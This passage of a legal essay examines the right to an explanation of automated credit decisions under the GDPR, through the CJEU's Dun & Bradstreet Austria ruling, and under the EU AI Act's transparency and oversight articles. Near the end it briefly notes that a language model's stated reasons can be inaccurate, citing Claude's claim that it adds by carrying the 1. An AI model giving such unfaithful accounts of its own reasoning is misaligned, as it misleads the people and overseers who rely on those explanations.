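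Selbst and Powles are right about the loan score, because anyone who knows the lender's rule can work out why the lender refused a particular applicant. With a large neural network, the weights and the data are enough to reproduce a refusal but not to understand it. So their argument holds only if somebody can describe the system in a form that people can reason with. People can rarely work out the general rule from the reasons for one refusal.

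### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, addressed the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the judgment calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy.

The GDPR still applies to the agency, even though the agency produced only the score and the operator made the decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court had held in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with a customer.

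CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency appealed, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Even if true, this would explain very little, because a model can give equal weight to living in a certain district and being over 40 either by adding a point for each or by subtracting a point for each.

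In 2019, an Austrian federal court ruled that the agency had broken the law, but the agency provided nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose. This included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

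The information CK had received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, yet the operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much the agency had to explain and whether CK was entitled to verify the explanation.

### Why a formula is not enough

The judges began by comparing the GDPR's wording across languages. The term for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" or "relevant" in some languages and to "important" in others, and the judges decided that all these meanings count. The Czech and Polish terms for "logic" can be translated as "procedure" and "principles", and the judges adopted both. They concluded that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result.

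The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand, so the judges held that a company can't comply just by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. Publishing a network's weights would therefore not be enough. A company doesn't necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm, but it has to give an explanation even if its system is complex.

The person must at least be able to understand which of their data the system used. The judges added that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The agency also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable score it had sent to CK.

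The lender in the first section could comply in a few lines because its model is readable. It could tell the refused applicant that it uses only income and debt, state the general rule about twice the debt, and explain the refusal by adding that either a debt below $15,000 or an income above $70,000 would have been enough for approval.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would compromise a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that such a rule is incompatible with the GDPR, because somebody has to weigh the competing interests in each case. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Disclosure can be full or partial, but trade secrets shouldn't lead to a refusal of all information.

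The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. CK therefore had no automatic right to see them, but a court could examine them and pass on what she needed. If an applicant suspects that a lender is stricter about debt in certain neighbourhoods, an authority could compare other applicants' cases without showing them to the applicant.

### Which kind of understanding the court asked for

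In one passage, the judges wrote that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person a genuine right to an explanation of both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced. They relied partly on recital 71. They also noted that the phrase about the logic involved appears in Articles 13 and 14, but didn't conclude that the phrase excludes explanations of individual decisions. On whether the right exists, the judgment is much closer to Selbst and Powles than to Wachter and colleagues.

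But the judges tied the general part to one person's case. The company has to explain the procedure it applied to that person's data, so that they can contest the decision. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise describes a person's right to know how the decision about them was made. This probably requires much less than a full account of the model's logic.

The suggestion about changed data is hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied". A counterfactual describes an effect of the procedure without describing the procedure itself, and the same counterfactual can be true of models with different rules. The judges didn't discuss this problem and left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough for CK.

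The two passages are compatible if the explanation a person is owed depends on what they want to contest. If the lender recorded the wrong debt, the applicant can use the $15,000 threshold to check whether correcting the mistake would change the result. The threshold is of little use to an applicant who suspects discrimination between neighbourhoods, and the lender might then have to explain more of the rule. The court's emphasis on contesting decisions supports this reading, although the court didn't decide the point.

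The judgment requires almost no explanation of the learning algorithm. The Vienna court had asked whether the agency must disclose where its parameters came from. The Luxembourg court's answer covers how a system uses personal data to reach a result, but doesn't mention where the parameters came from. A lender could apparently explain that debt counts twice as much as income without explaining how its past loans led to that weight.

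### The AI Act's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, distinguishes more clearly between explaining a decision and giving information about the system. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

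| Provision | Who gets the information | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | A person affected by a decision | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| Article 13 | The deployer | How to interpret and use the system's outputs, its accuracy and its known risks |
| Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | Its capacities and limitations, and how to override or stop it |

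Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. If a loan officer looks at a score and then refuses an applicant, the article could help the applicant in cases where the GDPR doesn't apply because the decision wasn't fully automated. It applies only if the person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so the GDPR takes priority where both would cover a case. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, written before the Act was adopted, questioned how much the article would add for this reason, but argued that it could still be useful.

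Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't mention logic. A bank might comply by saying that the score was decisive and that debt was the main reason for the refusal. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants a broader interpretation, and argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should guide how Article 86 is read, because both concern meaningful explanations that people need to use other rights. BEUC thinks an explanation should help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and has asked the EU for guidelines. Its argument from the purpose of explanations is reasonable, but the phrase "main elements" is weak support for requiring so much information about the system.

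Articles 13 and 14 concern the whole system, but they don't require anyone to know its logic either. Article 13 requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and relevant information about the training data. Most of this describes behaviour, which a provider can measure without looking inside the model. Recital 72 says deployers should be able to understand how the system works, which is a higher standard than the article sets.

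A provider can also leave out a fault it doesn't know about. The developers of a model like the one for pneumonia could report its accuracy correctly and still miss the mistake about asthma. Whether they had broken Article 13 would depend partly on whether the risk was foreseeable.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to detect anomalies and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available. Showing them the model's weights might not achieve this. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting a serious mistake.

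### What applies in December 2026

The GDPR right is the only one of these that a refused applicant can use now. The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

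Article 86 is in another chapter, and the amendments didn't postpone it. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian government manual for consumers, said the right would apply from 2 August 2026. Formally it does, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them doesn't apply yet. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposed delay, officials told member states that Article 86 would have no practical effect in the meantime. The final regulation replaces their proposed flexible timetable with fixed dates, but it postpones the same definition, so their reasoning still holds.

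The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exception for older systems refers to the whole regulation, so it may also exclude Article 86 requests about a private lender's old model.

### Whether anyone could explain a neural network to this standard

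Researchers have explained only some small neural networks and particular abilities of larger ones, so nobody could comply today with a law that required an explanation of the complete logic of a large network. Such a law would in effect ban large networks from making these decisions.

Neither the GDPR, as the court interprets it, nor the AI Act seems to require a full account of a large network, which would probably also be too long to count as concise. A lender that uses a network can list the data it receives, change the figure for an applicant's debt, run the network again and report the result. If the Vienna court's option is available, this may be enough for many applicants.

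The explanation still has to be true, and some popular methods are risky. A lender that sent out SHAP values, for example, could mislead applicants about what to change. If a language model made the decision, the lender couldn't safely rely on the model's stated reasons, which might be as inaccurate as Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the 1.

The lender could avoid much of this difficulty by using a readable model. The judgment gives companies a reason to do so, because a model's complexity does not excuse them from explaining its decisions. This reason is especially strong for tables of income and debt, where readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

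Checking the explanation would be harder. An authority that obtained a lender's secret network would have its weights but would understand them no better than researchers do. It could still run the network on thousands of applications to see whether the lender's explanation predicts the decisions.
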